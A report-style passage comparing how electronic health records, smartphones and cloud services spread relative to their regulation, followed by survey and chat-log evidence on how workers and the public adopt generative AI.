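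The same Act prohibited "information blocking", which means unreasonably interfering with the exchange of patients' electronic data, for example by charging a hospital excessive fees to send records to a rival's system. The detailed rule applied from April 2021, and software companies have been liable for fines of up to $1 million per violation since September 2023. Hospitals had complained in 2009 that their systems could not exchange data, and the subsidies then paid for thousands more installations before the rule applied.

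### Simulated drug orders

The best evidence on the safety of the installed systems comes from a voluntary test run by the Leapfrog Group, a non-profit organisation. A hospital enters made-up patients into its own records system, and a clinician then orders drugs that would be dangerous for them. Almost all these orders come from real cases in which patients were injured or died. The score is the percentage of the dangerous orders that trigger a warning or a block. The test also includes harmless orders, so a hospital can't score well by setting its system to warn about everything.

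*National Trends in the Safety Performance of Electronic Health Record Systems* (Classen, Holmgren and colleagues, 2020) analysed ten years of results from 2,314 hospitals.

| Type of check | 2009 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| All dangerous orders | 53.9% | 65.6% |
| Basic checks, such as allergies and interactions between drugs | 69.8% | 85.6% |
| Advanced checks, such as the patient's age, diagnosis or lab results | 29.6% | 46.1% |

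In 2018, the average system still missed about a third of the dangerous orders, including two thirds of those for drugs that were wrong for the patient's diagnosis.

The two years are not strictly comparable, because 157 hospitals took the test in 2009 and 1,812 did in 2018. If the earliest volunteers were unusually careful, the real improvement was larger than the table shows. Classen and colleagues also think that hospitals willing to take the test care more about safety than average. If so, the typical American hospital would have done worse. A missed warning doesn't always harm a patient, since a pharmacist may catch the mistake, but pharmacists missed it in some of the original cases.

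The choice of supplier explained only about 10 percent of the variation in scores. Each of the nine leading systems got a perfect score in at least one hospital, so the products could evidently perform well if hospitals set them up properly. Inspecting products before sale would therefore have missed much of the problem.

### How hard it is to go back

Hospitals can hardly give up electronic records now. Ascension, a chain of about 140 hospitals, lost access to its records for weeks after a ransomware attack in May 2024. Staff went back to paper, and some hospitals sent ambulances elsewhere.

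Changing supplier is possible but disruptive. In *Transitioning from One Electronic Health Record to Another*, Miake-Lye, Cogan and colleagues (2023) reviewed 40 publications and concluded that nearly everyone in the organisation has to change how they work. At one large health system, safety reports about children's medication rose fivefold and took three months to return to normal. At another, emergency waits recovered within a year, but the number of new patient visits was still down when the study ended. However, a study of 17 hospitals found no increase in deaths or readmissions.

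The market has become concentrated despite these costs. Kaufman Hall's *Epic increases lead in EHR market* shows the largest supplier, Epic, growing from 28 percent of acute care hospitals in 2018 to 42 percent in 2024. The top three suppliers' shares in Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic sees biggest year for hospital EHR growth* add up to 80 percent of hospitals and 90 percent of beds in 2024. Epic could not have grown so much if hospitals were unable to switch suppliers, so hospitals seem much more tied to electronic records in general than to any one supplier.

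A new rule could be easier to apply because three companies can update most of the country's systems. But if the rule required hospitals to set up their warnings differently, thousands of hospitals would still have to do that work. The concentration also gives the three companies a lot of influence over which newer products, such as AI note-taking, can work with hospital records.

### Whether oversight came late

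Electronic health records arguably had oversight from the start. Certification came before most hospitals bought their systems, and the early requirements for payment included checks for allergies and drug interactions. In 2012 the government added a requirement that suppliers test how easily clinicians could use the medication functions. In the simulated orders, basic checks like those for allergies and drug interactions scored far higher than advanced ones. That was already true in 2009, though, so certification can't explain the whole difference.

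Critics reply that the programme rewarded hospitals for having functions rather than for improving care. *The digital divide among U.S. Hospitals delivering health services* describes it as focused on processes and repeats the complaint that it became a "check the box" compliance program. As late as 2020, Classen and colleagues called the systems "largely unregulated with respect to safety". That slightly overstates the case, given the usability tests, but it fairly describes the systems as hospitals had installed them. The government already set the conditions for hospitals to earn some $21 billion, and could have made a yearly test with simulated orders one of them.

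The oversight lag depends heavily on which rule one counts. The share of hospitals with a basic system passed 50 percent between the 2012 and 2013 surveys. The certification rules were already in force, so by that standard there was no lag. If the rule has to concern the safety of the installed system, the lag was about eleven years. Medicare began asking hospitals in 2022 whether they had assessed the safety of their own systems that year, but didn't require them to answer yes until 2024.

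## Smartphones and cloud services

Smartphones and cloud services spread mostly through individuals and small teams who paid with their own money and didn't need anyone's permission. This is closer to how people start using a chatbot than the adoption of electronic records was, since hospitals bought those partly with federal money and managers made the decision for their staff.

### How the iPhone looked in 2007

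Companies such as Nokia and BlackBerry had sold smartphones (phones that also run apps and browse the web) for years before Apple released the iPhone in June 2007, but mass adoption came afterwards. Surveys and commentary from that spring and summer cover most of Rogers' attributes and made the iPhone look like a product for a minority.

The smartphone's advantage over separate devices seemed doubtful in rich countries. For *Anytime, Anyplace* (2007), the media agency Universal McCann asked 10,000 mobile phone users with internet access whether they liked the idea of one portable device for all their needs. In Mexico 79 percent completely agreed, compared with 31 percent in the United States. The agency saw "no real need" for such a device in the US, Germany and Japan, since people there could afford a separate phone, camera and music player.

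The iPhone's trialability was low because customers could handle one in a shop, but cancelling a contract after a month was expensive. Internet News' *Apple's iPhone Conundrum* (2007) describes a survey of 456 people shopping for a phone, in which only 10 percent were interested in an iPhone at full price ($499 or $599) with a two-year contract. Compatibility was mixed. About half of the respondents owned an iPod, Apple's music player, but only 6 percent said they would use an iPhone to replace both their phone and their music player. AT&T was the only carrier, and 17 percent said they would buy an iPhone if their own carrier sold it. Complexity was hard to judge because few people had typed on a glass screen. Only observability was clearly high, since people use phones in public and the press wrote about the iPhone constantly.

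Marketing experts disagreed about whether the iPhone would succeed. Ries' *iPhone predictions* (2007), an April blog post, predicts failure and names Microsoft's chief executive, Steve Ballmer, as another sceptic. The marketing writer Seth Godin predicted that Apple would sell two million iPhones in 2007, and it sold about 3.7 million.

The survey of phone shoppers shows how hard it is to turn such ratings into a forecast. Ten percent of the roughly 240 million American mobile subscriptions would have meant 24 million iPhones, while Apple was hoping to sell 10 million worldwide in 2008. Internet News nevertheless treated the 10 percent figure as bad news for Apple. People who volunteer for a survey on a phone-shopping website are probably keener than average, but even a third of that interest would have made the phone a success.

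The product also changed soon after people rated it. Apple cut the price of the more expensive model to $399 within ten weeks. In July 2008 it opened its App Store, and AT&T began selling a new model for $199 with a contract. In a master's thesis, *Adoption of smartphones*, Ekebom (2012) scores the iPhone well on most of the five attributes, counting in its favor the status it gave people who worked in advertising. Ekebom scored the phone after it had already taken off, so the scores are weak evidence of what a forecaster could have known in 2007.

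### Pew's ownership series

Pew Research Center's *Americans' Use of Mobile Devices in 2026* (2026) gives the share of American adults who own a smartphone. For each year with a survey, the table shows the last one.

| Survey | Own a smartphone |
|---|---|
| May 2011 | 35% |
| December 2012 | 45% |
| October 2013 | 58% |
| December 2014 | 59% |
| November 2015 | 69% |
| November 2016 | 77% |
| January 2018 | 77% |
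| February 2019 | 81% |
| February 2021 | 85% |
| September 2023 | 90% |
| June 2024 | 91% |
| June 2025 | 91% |
| June 2026 | 91% |

Smartphone ownership first passed 50 percent in January 2013. A logistic curve through the May 2011 and October 2013 figures, with a ceiling of 100 percent, reaches 80 percent in June 2016. Actual ownership reached that level between January 2018 and February 2019, about two years later. The curve is further off by February 2021, when it gives 96 percent and the survey figure was 85. As with the internet, the last part of the population took much longer to adopt smartphones than the curve implies. Some of the rise after 2021 may come from Pew's switch from telephone interviews to online and postal questionnaires.

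Teenagers were ahead of adults in smartphone access. Pew Research Center's *Teen device use over time* shows that 73 percent of teenagers had access to a smartphone in 2014–15. By 2018, 95 percent had one or could use one, according to a Pew article that the World Economic Forum (2018) republished.

### One device and several oversight lags

The dates of the main American rules on phones are spread over a quarter of a century, although they concern much the same device.

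| Problem | Rule | In effect | Compared with majority smartphone ownership |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drivers holding phones | New York's ban | December 2001 | 11 years before |
| Drivers texting | Washington State's ban | January 2008 | 5 years before |
| Police tracking suspects | *Carpenter v. United States* | June 2018 | 5 years after |
| Phones in class | Florida's law | July 2023 | 10 years after |
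| Companies selling location data | Oregon's ban | January 2026 | 13 years after |

Washington's governor approved the state's ban on texting while driving, *House Bill 1214* (Washington State Legislature, 2007), seven weeks before the iPhone went on sale. Thirty-nine states had a similar law by the end of 2012, just before most adults owned a smartphone. By 2016, 46 did, according to the Dutch road safety institute SWOV (2016).

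Early bans on phone use behind the wheel did not solve the problem of distracted driving. RCR Wireless News' *Cellphone driving bans continue to gain steam* cites a study which found that compliance with New York's ban rose at first, then fell back to its level before the law. Washington's ban covered reading, writing and sending messages, which suited the phones of 2007 but left out watching videos. The state replaced it with a broader law in 2017. Crashes involving distracted drivers still killed 3,275 Americans in 2023.

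Tracking took much longer to reach the courts. In *Carpenter*, the Supreme Court held that police had needed a warrant to obtain 127 days of records showing which phone masts a robbery suspect's phone had connected to. Eight years later, it decided *Chatrie v. United States*, which concerned a few hours of location data from Google, as UNC School of Government's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) explains. The police had asked Google which phones were near a bank at the time of a robbery, and the Court ruled 6–3 that this was also a search. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) quotes Justice Elena Kagan's view that people do not share private information just by doing "the ordinary things cellphone users do". The majority left lower courts to decide whether the warrant was good enough, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss.

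Both decisions interpret the Fourth Amendment, which dates from 1791, so neither is a specific rule. They illustrate the difficulty that Bennett Moses describes as uncertainty over how existing law applies. They also limit only the government, so an advertiser could go on buying the same data. Oregon's ban is one of the few state laws that deal with that trade.

Another measure of adoption would change the table's figures but not its order. The driving laws and *Carpenter* apply to every mobile phone, and 62 percent of adults had one by October 2002. The texting ban came five years after that, and *Carpenter* more than fifteen.

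### Why the lags differed

The speed of adoption can't explain why rules for the same device differ. Ignorance of the harm, which Collingridge stressed, doesn't explain much either. In April 2011, when about a third of adults owned a smartphone, two researchers revealed that iPhones were keeping a file of everywhere they had been. A Senate subcommittee held a hearing within weeks, and Senator Al Franken introduced a location privacy bill in June, but it never became law.

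A better explanation is that states already had traffic laws and police to enforce them. House Bill 1214 only added a section to Washington's existing traffic code. No American agency had a comparable role in regulating location data. The harm from texting while driving is also easy to understand, because a crash has a time, a place and a victim, whereas someone whose phone data reveals visits to a clinic may never find out who bought it.

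The other likely reason is that different groups benefit from each use. Hardly any business depends on people texting while they drive. App makers, advertisers and data brokers all earn money from location data, and the police found it useful too. Many parents wanted their children to have phones at school.

Driving had both advantages, so these cases cannshow which mattered more. They do suggest forecasting each harm from an AI use separately. When a lawyer files a brief with invented citations, a judge can impose a fine the same month. A teenager who becomes dependent on a chatbot is more like the phone owner whose location is for sale.

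### School phone bans

Most public schools banned phones before smartphones were common, and many later lifted their bans. CBS News' *'Another Learning Tool'* reports that the share of public schools prohibiting phone use fell from more than 90 percent in 2009–10 to about 66 percent in 2015–16. Among high schools, it fell from 80 to 35 percent. Parents wanted to be able to reach their children, and teachers had begun to use phones in lessons. NEA Today reports that some schools had become resigned to phones, and that many worried about students who could only get online with a phone.

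The trend then reversed, and by February 2025, 77 percent of public schools prohibited phones in every class, although only 55 percent of high schools did, according to the National Center for Education Statistics' *More than Half of Public School Leaders Say Cell Phones Hurt Academic* (2025). States had mostly left the matter to schools and districts until Florida passed its law in 2023. By May 2026, 40 more states had new restrictions (Education Next, 2026). These restrictions spread faster than the earlier texting bans, which took nine years to reach 46 states.

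School phone bans also spread before there was much evidence that they worked. "The available evidence is largely people's hunches," the economist David Figlio told Chalkbeat (*A new study confirms a hunch*, 2025) when he and Umut Özek released a study of a large Florida district. They compared schools where students had used their phones a lot before the ban with schools where students had used them less. Suspensions rose in the first year of the ban. In the second year, test scores rose by 0.6 percentile points more at the heavy-use schools.

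Allcott, Baron and colleagues (2026), in *The Effects of School Phone Bans*, examined a stricter method, having students lock their phones in a magnetic pouch for the day. They compared schools across the country that adopted pouches with similar schools that didn't. Teachers at the adopting schools reported that the share of students using phones in class for personal reasons fell from 61 to 13 percent. Phone signals on school grounds fell by about 30 percent by the third year, but those include signals from adults' phones and from phones that are on but not in use.

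Test scores hardly changed, and Allcott and colleagues could rule out an average improvement of more than about 0.008 standard deviations. Scores rose slightly in high schools and fell slightly in middle schools. Students' well-being fell in the first year after adoption but was above its starting level by the second. Most of the adopting schools already had weaker rules, so the study measures the effect of moving from a weak rule to a strict one. A school with no rule might gain more.

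A Harvard study in November 2026 used individual students' scores and found a gain of 0.0087 standard deviations, enough to move a student in the middle of the distribution up about a third of a percentile point. Barshay (2026), in *Three studies in a row show teeny-tiny or zero academic gains*, notes that the researchers presented this gain as one to two extra weeks of learning a year. Thomas Kane, who led the study, argues that the result is still good value because a phone pouch costs only about $25.

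The studies' headlines differ, but all of them find average effects on test scores close to zero. Research abroad is more mixed. Allcott and colleagues cite gains in England, Spain and Rio de Janeiro and no effect in Sweden. The size of the drop in phone use is the more surprising result for oversight. Nearly every American teenager had a smartphone, yet schools removed most personal use from the classroom within a few years. Even an almost universal use can be reversed in a place where somebody has the authority and the physical means to stop it.

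Giving up the smartphone altogether would be much harder. Pew Research Center found that 16 percent of adults, and 29 percent of those in households earning less than $30,000, own a smartphone but have no broadband at home. Tracking is also harder to undo than classroom use, because a mobile network needs a phone's approximate location to connect a call.

### Cloud storage at fifteen cents a gigabyte

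Cloud computing means renting storage, processing or software over the internet instead of owning the machines. The modern business largely began on 14 March 2006, when Amazon launched a storage service called S3. The launch announcement, *S3 Provides Application Programming Interface for Highly Scalable Reliable, Low-Latency Storage*, lists a price of $0.15 per gigabyte per month, with no minimum fee. A developer could open an account with a credit card and start the same day, while buying a server usually required a purchase order and someone's approval.

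In the early reports, the attributes look favourable for small customers. Their relative advantage was not having to buy or maintain equipment. Compatibility was good for people who were already writing web software, and Network Computing's *Amazon Launches Storage Service That Could Bring Closer Competition With Google* (2006) reports that about 150,000 developers had already registered with Amazon, some of whom had asked for help with storage. According to Amazon, one of the first customers was CastingWords, a transcription company whose clients included radio shows and preachers. Complexity was low for programmers, but S3 had no ordinary screen for uploading files, which made it too difficult for everyone else. Trialability was very high. Observability was low, since a visitor to a website can't tell who owns the disks.

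Large organisations had more reasons to hesitate. In February 2009, computer scientists at the University of California, Berkeley, published a list of ten obstacles to cloud computing. The top three were outages, confidentiality and the difficulty of moving data to another supplier. A bank reading this list would have scored the cloud low on compatibility.

eWeek's *Amazons Banks Rise with Online Storage Content* (2006) reports that S3 held more than 800 million objects by that August. This measures how much customers stored, and a few heavy users could account for most of it. The best long series on adoption by businesses comes from Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, which asks firms with at least ten employees whether they pay for cloud services. About 19 percent did in 2014, 26 percent in 2018, 36 percent in 2020, 41 percent in 2021 and 45 percent in 2023. The figures from 2020 on leave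 out the UK.

By this count the cloud spread slowly. Seventeen years after S3 appeared, fewer than half of European firms were paying for any cloud service, even email. The ratings for small developers would have predicted faster adoption. Large European firms have adopted the cloud more than small ones, whereas the ratings for large organisations might have predicted the reverse. Large firms had more to lose, but they also had engineers who could use it.

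### Shadow IT

Employees also used a lot of technology for work that their IT departments had not approved, known in the industry as "shadow IT." In a 2013 survey by the research firm Frost & Sullivan, more than 80 percent of respondents admitted to using unapproved cloud software in their jobs. IT staff did so at least as often as other employees.

People may not remember or admit everything they use, so network traffic is better evidence than a survey. In 2015, IT departments estimated that their organisations used an average of 51 cloud services, while the network company Cisco counted 730. A survey of IT departments would have missed more than nine tenths of them.

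Both figures come from companies with a commercial interest in the subject. McAfee, which makes security software, sponsored the 2013 survey, and Cisco sold a service for finding shadow IT. Cisco's count also doesn't measure how much each service was used. A service might be counted because one employee opened a shared file there, just as it would be if a department kept its customer records there. But even if nine in ten of the extra services were trivial and were left out, the IT departments would have known about fewer than half of the services that remained.

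Employees later did much the same with AI chatbots. This was possible both times because a single user could start cheaply, without installing anything the IT department would notice.

### When cloud rules arrived

The US government acted early to protect its own data. In December 2011 it set up FedRAMP, a programme that reviews and approves the security of cloud services before federal agencies use them. But GAO reported in 2019 that 15 of 24 agencies did not always use FedRAMP, and one of them had 90 cloud services that had not gone through it.

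Rules on the economy's dependence on a few suppliers took much longer.

| Date | Rule |
|---|---|
| 1 January 2025 | The UK's regime for critical third parties starts to apply |
| 17 January 2025 | The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) starts to apply |
| 12 September 2025 | The EU Data Act's rules on switching start to apply |
| 12 January 2027 | The Data Act is due to ban charges for switching |

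The financial rules address the danger that one supplier's failure could stop many banks at once. European banks had followed supervisors' recommendations on cloud contracts since 2018, but those put the responsibility on each bank. A bank can check its own contract with Amazon, but it can do little about competitors that have signed the same one. DORA lets supervisors examine the suppliers directly, and in November 2025 they named 19 critical ones, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. The British regime applies only to suppliers that the Treasury designates, and the Treasury had designated none by the end of 2025.

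The lag again varied by harm, with FedRAMP coming five years after S3 and DORA almost nineteen. A government can set conditions for its own purchases without passing a law, as the US did with FedRAMP. Dependence on a few suppliers becomes a problem only once many firms have adopted the cloud. There was little such dependence to regulate in 2011, so part of DORA's lag was the time the harm took to appear.

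In July 2025, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority concluded an investigation of the cloud market. It found that Amazon and Microsoft each received 30 to 40 percent of British spending on cloud infrastructure, and that fewer than 1 percent of customers switched supplier in a year. The authority partly blamed fees for moving data out and technical differences between suppliers. Customers might also stay because they are satisfied, but the Berkeley scientists had identified the difficulty of moving data as an obstacle sixteen years earlier, when few customers had much data in the cloud.

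A company with enough engineers can leave a cloud provider. Dropbox first stored its customers' files on Amazon's S3, but by 2016 it had moved about 90 percent of them to its own machines, and it saved nearly $75 million over the next two years. A dental practice whose booking software runs on Amazon's cloud can't do this, and may not know that it depends on Amazon.

On 20 October 2025, a software fault at Amazon's data centres in Northern Virginia deleted the internet address of a database service, so other programs could no longer find it. Amazon restored the address in about three hours, but the knock-on failures lasted most of the day. Snapchat, the messaging app Signal and the payment app Venmo stopped working for many users, as did the websites of Lloyds Bank and the British tax authority.

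### Trialability and approval steps

Trialability seems to have mattered a great deal in the history of cloud services, because it determined whether an approval step could hold anyone back. An employee who can try a service for $1.50 does not need to request a budget, so the employer has no occasion to refuse. A forecaster who relied on the meta-analyses would give trialability little weight, because they found it to be among the weakest predictors of adoption.

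Correlations would miss the effect of trialability on adoption for two reasons. S3 cost the same for every developer, so a study of its customers would find little variation in how easy it was to try. Studies of organisations also tend to rely on managers' reports of what the organisation has adopted. A manager who knows of 51 services will report on those 51, and the services most likely to be missing are those that staff chose because they were easy to try.

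The smartphone is weaker evidence for this argument. Individuals could get one without asking permission, as they could with cloud services, but an adult buying a phone for private use needed no permission anyway. Smartphones were also hard to try in 2007. Being easy to try became important once owners could download an app for free and delete it a minute later.

Cloud services were also hard to see in use, which helped users avoid approval. A teacher can see a phone on a desk and a school can lock it in a pouch, but an IT department needs monitoring software to see a browser tab. A forecaster should therefore expect an approval step for an AI use to hold only if starting would be expensive for one person or if someone else would notice.

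### The limits of hand-picked cases

This history includes electronic health records, smartphones and cloud services because they spread, and Rogers criticised the same selection bias in his own field. These cases therefore can't show how often a technology that is easy to try before adopting spreads faster than the rules that govern it.

The political scientist Barbara Geddes showed in 1990 that such samples can mislead. Scholars had noticed that fast-growing economies such as South Korea and Taiwan had repressed their trade unions, and some concluded that repression helped growth. When Geddes included developing countries that had grown slowly, the relationship nearly disappeared.

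Google+, a social network that opened in 2011, would be a good addition to the sample. It was free, took minutes to join and came from a company that nearly every internet user knew. In 2018 Google disclosed that 90 percent of visits lasted less than five seconds, and it closed the consumer version the following year. A forecaster who had concluded from cloud services that products that are easy to try spread faster than oversight can follow would have wrongly expected Google+ to do the same.

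This problem affects comparisons within a case less. The lags for driving and tracking concern the same phones, so choosing a successful device does not by itself explain why one lag was longer. But the harms were also hand-picked. US regulators set limits on radiation from mobile phones in 1996, and from July 2015 California required new smartphones to have a "kill switch" that makes them useless to thieves. Adding radiation and theft to the table would make American oversight of phones look considerably quicker.

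For a fairer sample, researchers could take every product that one technology magazine reviewed in 2007, rate each from the reviews, and then look up how far it spread and when any rule for it took effect. Most would probably have needed no rule, because hardly anyone bought them.

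## Surveys and chat logs of AI use

Unlike the histories of successful technologies, the data on generative AI also cover uses that have not caught on. Economists have asked American workers about hundreds of tasks, including many for which hardly anyone uses AI.

Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin, David Deming and Tyler Schumacher report the results in a working paper for Equitable Growth. Between August 2025 and May 2026, they added questions about tasks to four waves of the survey that supplies the overall US adoption series. Each wave covered about 5,000 people.

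### How the survey measured tasks

Asking each worker about 2,000 tasks would have taken too long, so workers first gave their job title and then saw the ten most important tasks for that occupation according to O*NET, a US government database of what each job involves. They ticked the tasks they performed, 4.7 on average, and then the ones for which they regularly used generative AI. A task's adoption rate is the share of the people performing it who use AI for it.

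The highest rates were about 61 percent, for reading documents to gather technical information and for preparing research reports. Nobody in the sample used AI to drive trucks or collect biological specimens from patients. Task rates from different waves correlated at about .75, so they reflect much more than noise. The rates are probably a little low, because workers may not count AI inside other software, such as automatic writing suggestions.

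Use was wide but shallow. In four out of five occupations, more than 20 percent of workers used AI, but only about one occupation in six passed 70 percent, and no task did. The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* reports from the same survey that in the second quarter of 2026, 39.2 percent of employed adults had used generative AI for work in the previous week, but it assisted only 6.3 percent of all work hours. If users and non-users work similar hours, AI assists about 16 percent of a user's hours, or six to seven hours in a 40-hour week. Most workers could probably still give up that help without much trouble.

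### Exposure scores as forecasts

An exposure score estimates how much AI could help with a task or occupation. In the best-known set, Eloundou and colleagues judged whether a language model could at least double a worker's productivity at each task. Such a score resembles Rogers' relative advantage, except that it concerns what AI could do rather than what workers think of it.

The scores all predate the survey, so they avoid the problem of ratings made after adoption. The table shows how much of the variation in adoption rates each score explains.

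| Exposure score | Across occupations | Across tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Eloundou and colleagues, least capable AI assumed | 5% | 7% |
| Eloundou and colleagues, middle version | 40% | 34% |
| Eloundou and colleagues, most capable AI assumed | 50% | 44% |
| Felten and colleagues, based on the abilities a job needs | 53% | – |
| Webb, based on the wording of patents | 23% | – |
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues, a 2018 score for machine learning | 0.6% | – |

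Explaining half of the variation is a good result for ratings made in advance. But a forecaster would have had to choose among the scores without knowing which would work, and the worst one would have been useless.

The scores are much worse at predicting individual workers' AI use than occupational averages, as in the older research on attributes. The best score explains 53 percent of the variation across occupations but only 9 percent of the variation in which workers use AI. A regulator who wants to know how widely a profession will use AI can work with averages.

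### Where the scores were wrong

The economists also used the most successful of the three exposure scores by Eloundou and colleagues to predict each occupation's adoption rate. These are some of the largest errors.

| Occupation | Predicted use | Actual use |
|---|---|---|
| Medical secretaries and administrative assistants | 61% | 17% |
| Receptionists and information clerks | 54% | 8% |
| Bank tellers | 52% | 18% |
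| Chief executives | 52% | 80% |
| Special education teachers | 39% | 71% |
| Construction equipment operators | 20% | 61% |

The Equitable Growth paper suggests that compliance requirements, fixed procedures, limits on sharing confidential data, weaker computer skills and little incentive to experiment may reduce clerical workers' use of AI. It describes the occupations that use AI more than predicted as relatively autonomous. People who organise their own work can try new tools and benefit from any time they save.

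These explanations are plausible, but the survey measured neither autonomy nor compliance barriers. Laundry and dry-cleaning workers also used AI much more than predicted (49 percent, compared with a predicted 21 percent), and they don't obviously have much autonomy. Some of the gaps are probably due to chance, because the comparison includes occupations with as few as 20 respondents, for which the margin of error is about 20 points either way.

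Another possibility is that the scores were right about clerical work but the clerks aren't the ones using the AI. If a bank installs a chatbot that answers customers directly, its tellers can truthfully say they don't use AI.

The results for individual tasks don't fit well with a simple rule that liability slows adoption. Only 5 percent of the people who prescribe treatments or medical devices used AI for it, compared with a predicted 26 percent. But 50 percent of those who research laws and precedents did, compared with a predicted 28 percent, even though lawyers are also liable for their mistakes. This may be partly because a lawyer can consult a chatbot in private, while a prescription usually goes through software that a hospital or clinic controls.

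The survey also had no question about what had stopped people from using AI. The low rate for prescribing could mean that oversight works, that doctors worry about being sued, or that they don't need help choosing a drug. It is therefore weak evidence that risky uses spread slowly even without oversight.

### From one task to the next

Some people use AI for many of their tasks, while others doing the same work use it for none. The task explains 11 percent of the variation in whether a worker uses AI for it, and the task and the worker together explain 44 percent. Age, sex, race and education account for very little of the differences between workers.

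One explanation is that people learn to use AI on one task and then apply it to others. Users with at least six months' experience used AI for about 0.4 more tasks than newer users, after adjusting for occupation and the number of tasks they performed. But early users may have been keener from the start.

To get around this, the economists predicted each worker's AI use from how often other people used AI for the same tasks. Someone whose job includes several tasks that people often use AI for has more reason to learn it, regardless of how keen they are. They estimated that using AI for 10 percentage points more of one's other tasks raised the chance of using it for a given task by 5 to 7 percentage points. Using AI at work also made people more likely to use it at home.

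The method assumes that people who are keen on AI don't seek out jobs full of tasks suited to it. Comparing workers within broad occupational groups, such as business and finance, reduces the bias if they do. Within detailed occupations, people's tasks were too similar for the test to work.

If experience with AI carries over from routine tasks to sensitive ones, people may start using it for sensitive tasks without a separate decision to adopt it. A school counsellor who writes newsletters with a chatbot already has the account and the habit when a difficult case comes up, so the head teacher might never receive a proposal to use AI for counselling. The share of counsellors who use AI for any task could therefore be a better early warning than their opinions about using it for counselling.

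### Why chat logs give a different picture

AI companies can count conversations instead of asking people how they use AI. Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft have each used AI classifiers to sort chats by O*NET task. The Equitable Growth paper calculates each task's share of AI use in the survey and in the three companies' logs, then correlates these shares across 332 tasks.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Microsoft |
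|---|---|---|---|
| Worker survey | .11 | .34 | .10 |
| OpenAI | – | .38 | .26 |
| Anthropic | – | – | .08 |

All six correlations are below .4, and the paper attributes much of the disagreement to how the classifiers label chats. An O*NET task combines an activity with the purpose it serves in a particular job. If an economics professor asks a chatbot to analyse data for a paper, the correct task is researching topics in their area of expertise. Without information that the user is a professor, a classifier may well assign a general data analysis task that O*NET doesn't list for economics professors.

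Classifiers therefore assign chats from every kind of job to tasks with generic names. OpenAI's classifier put 15 percent of chats under editing written materials, but only 2.4 percent of workers have an occupation for which O*NET lists that task. Other workers edit as part of another task, such as drafting a contract. Anthropic's largest category was designing computer systems, at 17 percent, and Microsoft's was gathering information, at 23 percent. The largest task in the survey had only 4 percent.

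Missing occupations can't be the whole explanation, because three classifiers that lack the same occupations should make similar mistakes and so produce similar results. Their rankings of the tasks are fairly similar, with rank correlations of .62 to .69, so a few very large categories cause much of the disagreement. Sorting the tasks into nine broad kinds of work raises the correlation between OpenAI and Anthropic to .94, which suggests that their results differed mostly because of labeling. Microsoft's correlations remain at .26 with OpenAI and .04 with Anthropic, perhaps because people actually use its Copilot assistant for different things.

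Chat counts also measure something other than adoption:

chats about a task = people who do the task × share who use AI for it × chats each of them needs

The last term can vary a lot. According to Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026), the median conversation that produces a blog post or article takes 13 rounds in its chat products but a single prompt in Claude Code, which works more independently. Counting messages, as OpenAI does, would therefore give a typical post written in chat 13 times the weight of one written in Claude Code. Logs also leave out everyone who doesn't use the product, so they can't give an adoption rate by themselves.

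A product's users may differ from the workforce as a whole. *Who Uses AI?* (Yin and Ogut, 2026) compares each occupational group's share of conversations with its share of employment, and the ratio between the two varies by a factor of 72 across 22 groups. A survey of a few hundred nurses or lawyers is better evidence of how many of them use AI than a million chats are.

### The newest company reports

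Chin and Richmond (2026), in *Work at the Frontier*, partly solve the problem of missing occupations. They analysed more than 800,000 work messages from American ChatGPT users who had stated their role when signing up for a business account. A classifier labelled 61.5 percent of the messages as generic. Another 21.8 percent belonged to the user's own occupation and 16.8 percent to a different one.

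Professional standards usually bind only members of the profession, so they usually don't cover people who message an AI about another occupation's tasks. Calculating financial data was among the three most common finance tasks in each of the seven groups outside finance. An accountant who does this carelessly may face a disciplinary body, but a salesperson won't. Forecasters should therefore count everyone who does the task, including people without a licence. Chin and Richmond couldn't tell whether these users would have done the same work without AI, or whether anyone acted on the answers.

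The June report from Anthropic includes a survey of about 9,700 Claude users and links their answers to samples of their sessions. Managers made up 23 percent of respondents, while management tasks made up 4 percent of sessions. Anthropic attributes this to managers using Claude for things other than managing. The classifier may also miss some management tasks, since a manager's request to shorten an email looks like anybody else's.

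The companies' figures for personal use also differ. In the Anthropic report, about 35 percent of conversations in its chat products are personal on weekdays and just under 50 percent at weekends. ITPro's *OpenAI just revealed what people really use ChatGPT for* reports that more than 70 percent of ChatGPT use in 2025 was unrelated to work, but the underlying study left out business accounts. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) extends the series to September 2026 and still excludes enterprise accounts and the coding tool Codex. OpenAI warns that the data probably understate business and technical use.

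AI use is also becoming more varied. The Decoder's *Anthropic's new data shows AI skill builds over time* reports that the ten most common tasks fell from 24 percent to 19 percent of Claude.ai traffic in the three months to February 2026. OpenAI's *Enterprise signals* reports that the gap in AI use is widening between the tenth of corporate customers who use it most and those in the middle.

### What people ask chatbots for, and why half of adults don't

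Surveys of the general public cover people whom workplace surveys miss. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 American adults in February 2026. Forty-nine percent used chatbots, and 24 percent did so every day.

| Purpose | Share of all adults |
|---|---|
| Searching for information | 42% |
| Tasks at work | 38% (of employed adults) |
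| Fun or entertainment | 25% |
| Making or editing images or videos | 24% |
| Medical advice | 20% |
| Diet and fitness information | 20% |
| News | 13% |
| Emotional support or advice | 10% |
| Companionship | 4% |

A fifth of adults use AI for medical advice, but only 5 percent of prescribers use it to prescribe. Patients need nobody's approval to ask a chatbot about a symptom. The survey answers don't measure risk, though, because someone who asks how to treat a cold counts the same as someone who asks whether to stop taking a heart drug.

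More adults read AI summaries in search results (60 percent) than use chatbots. Search engines put these summaries at the top of the page, so people barely have to decide to use them. Rogers' attributes describe how people weigh an innovation before choosing it, so they explain little about the use of AI features added to products people already have.

Pew asked non-users about five possible reasons for not using chatbots. Sixty percent named lack of interest as a major reason, 54 percent concern about their personal information, 45 percent distrust of the answers and 29 percent not knowing how to use a chatbot. Only 3 percent were worried about being judged. Lack of interest suggests low relative advantage or poor compatibility, and these seem to matter more than complexity, as they do in the meta-analyses. Privacy and accuracy fit Rogers' scheme less well. The list didn't include being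 forbidden to use chatbots by an employer or professional body.

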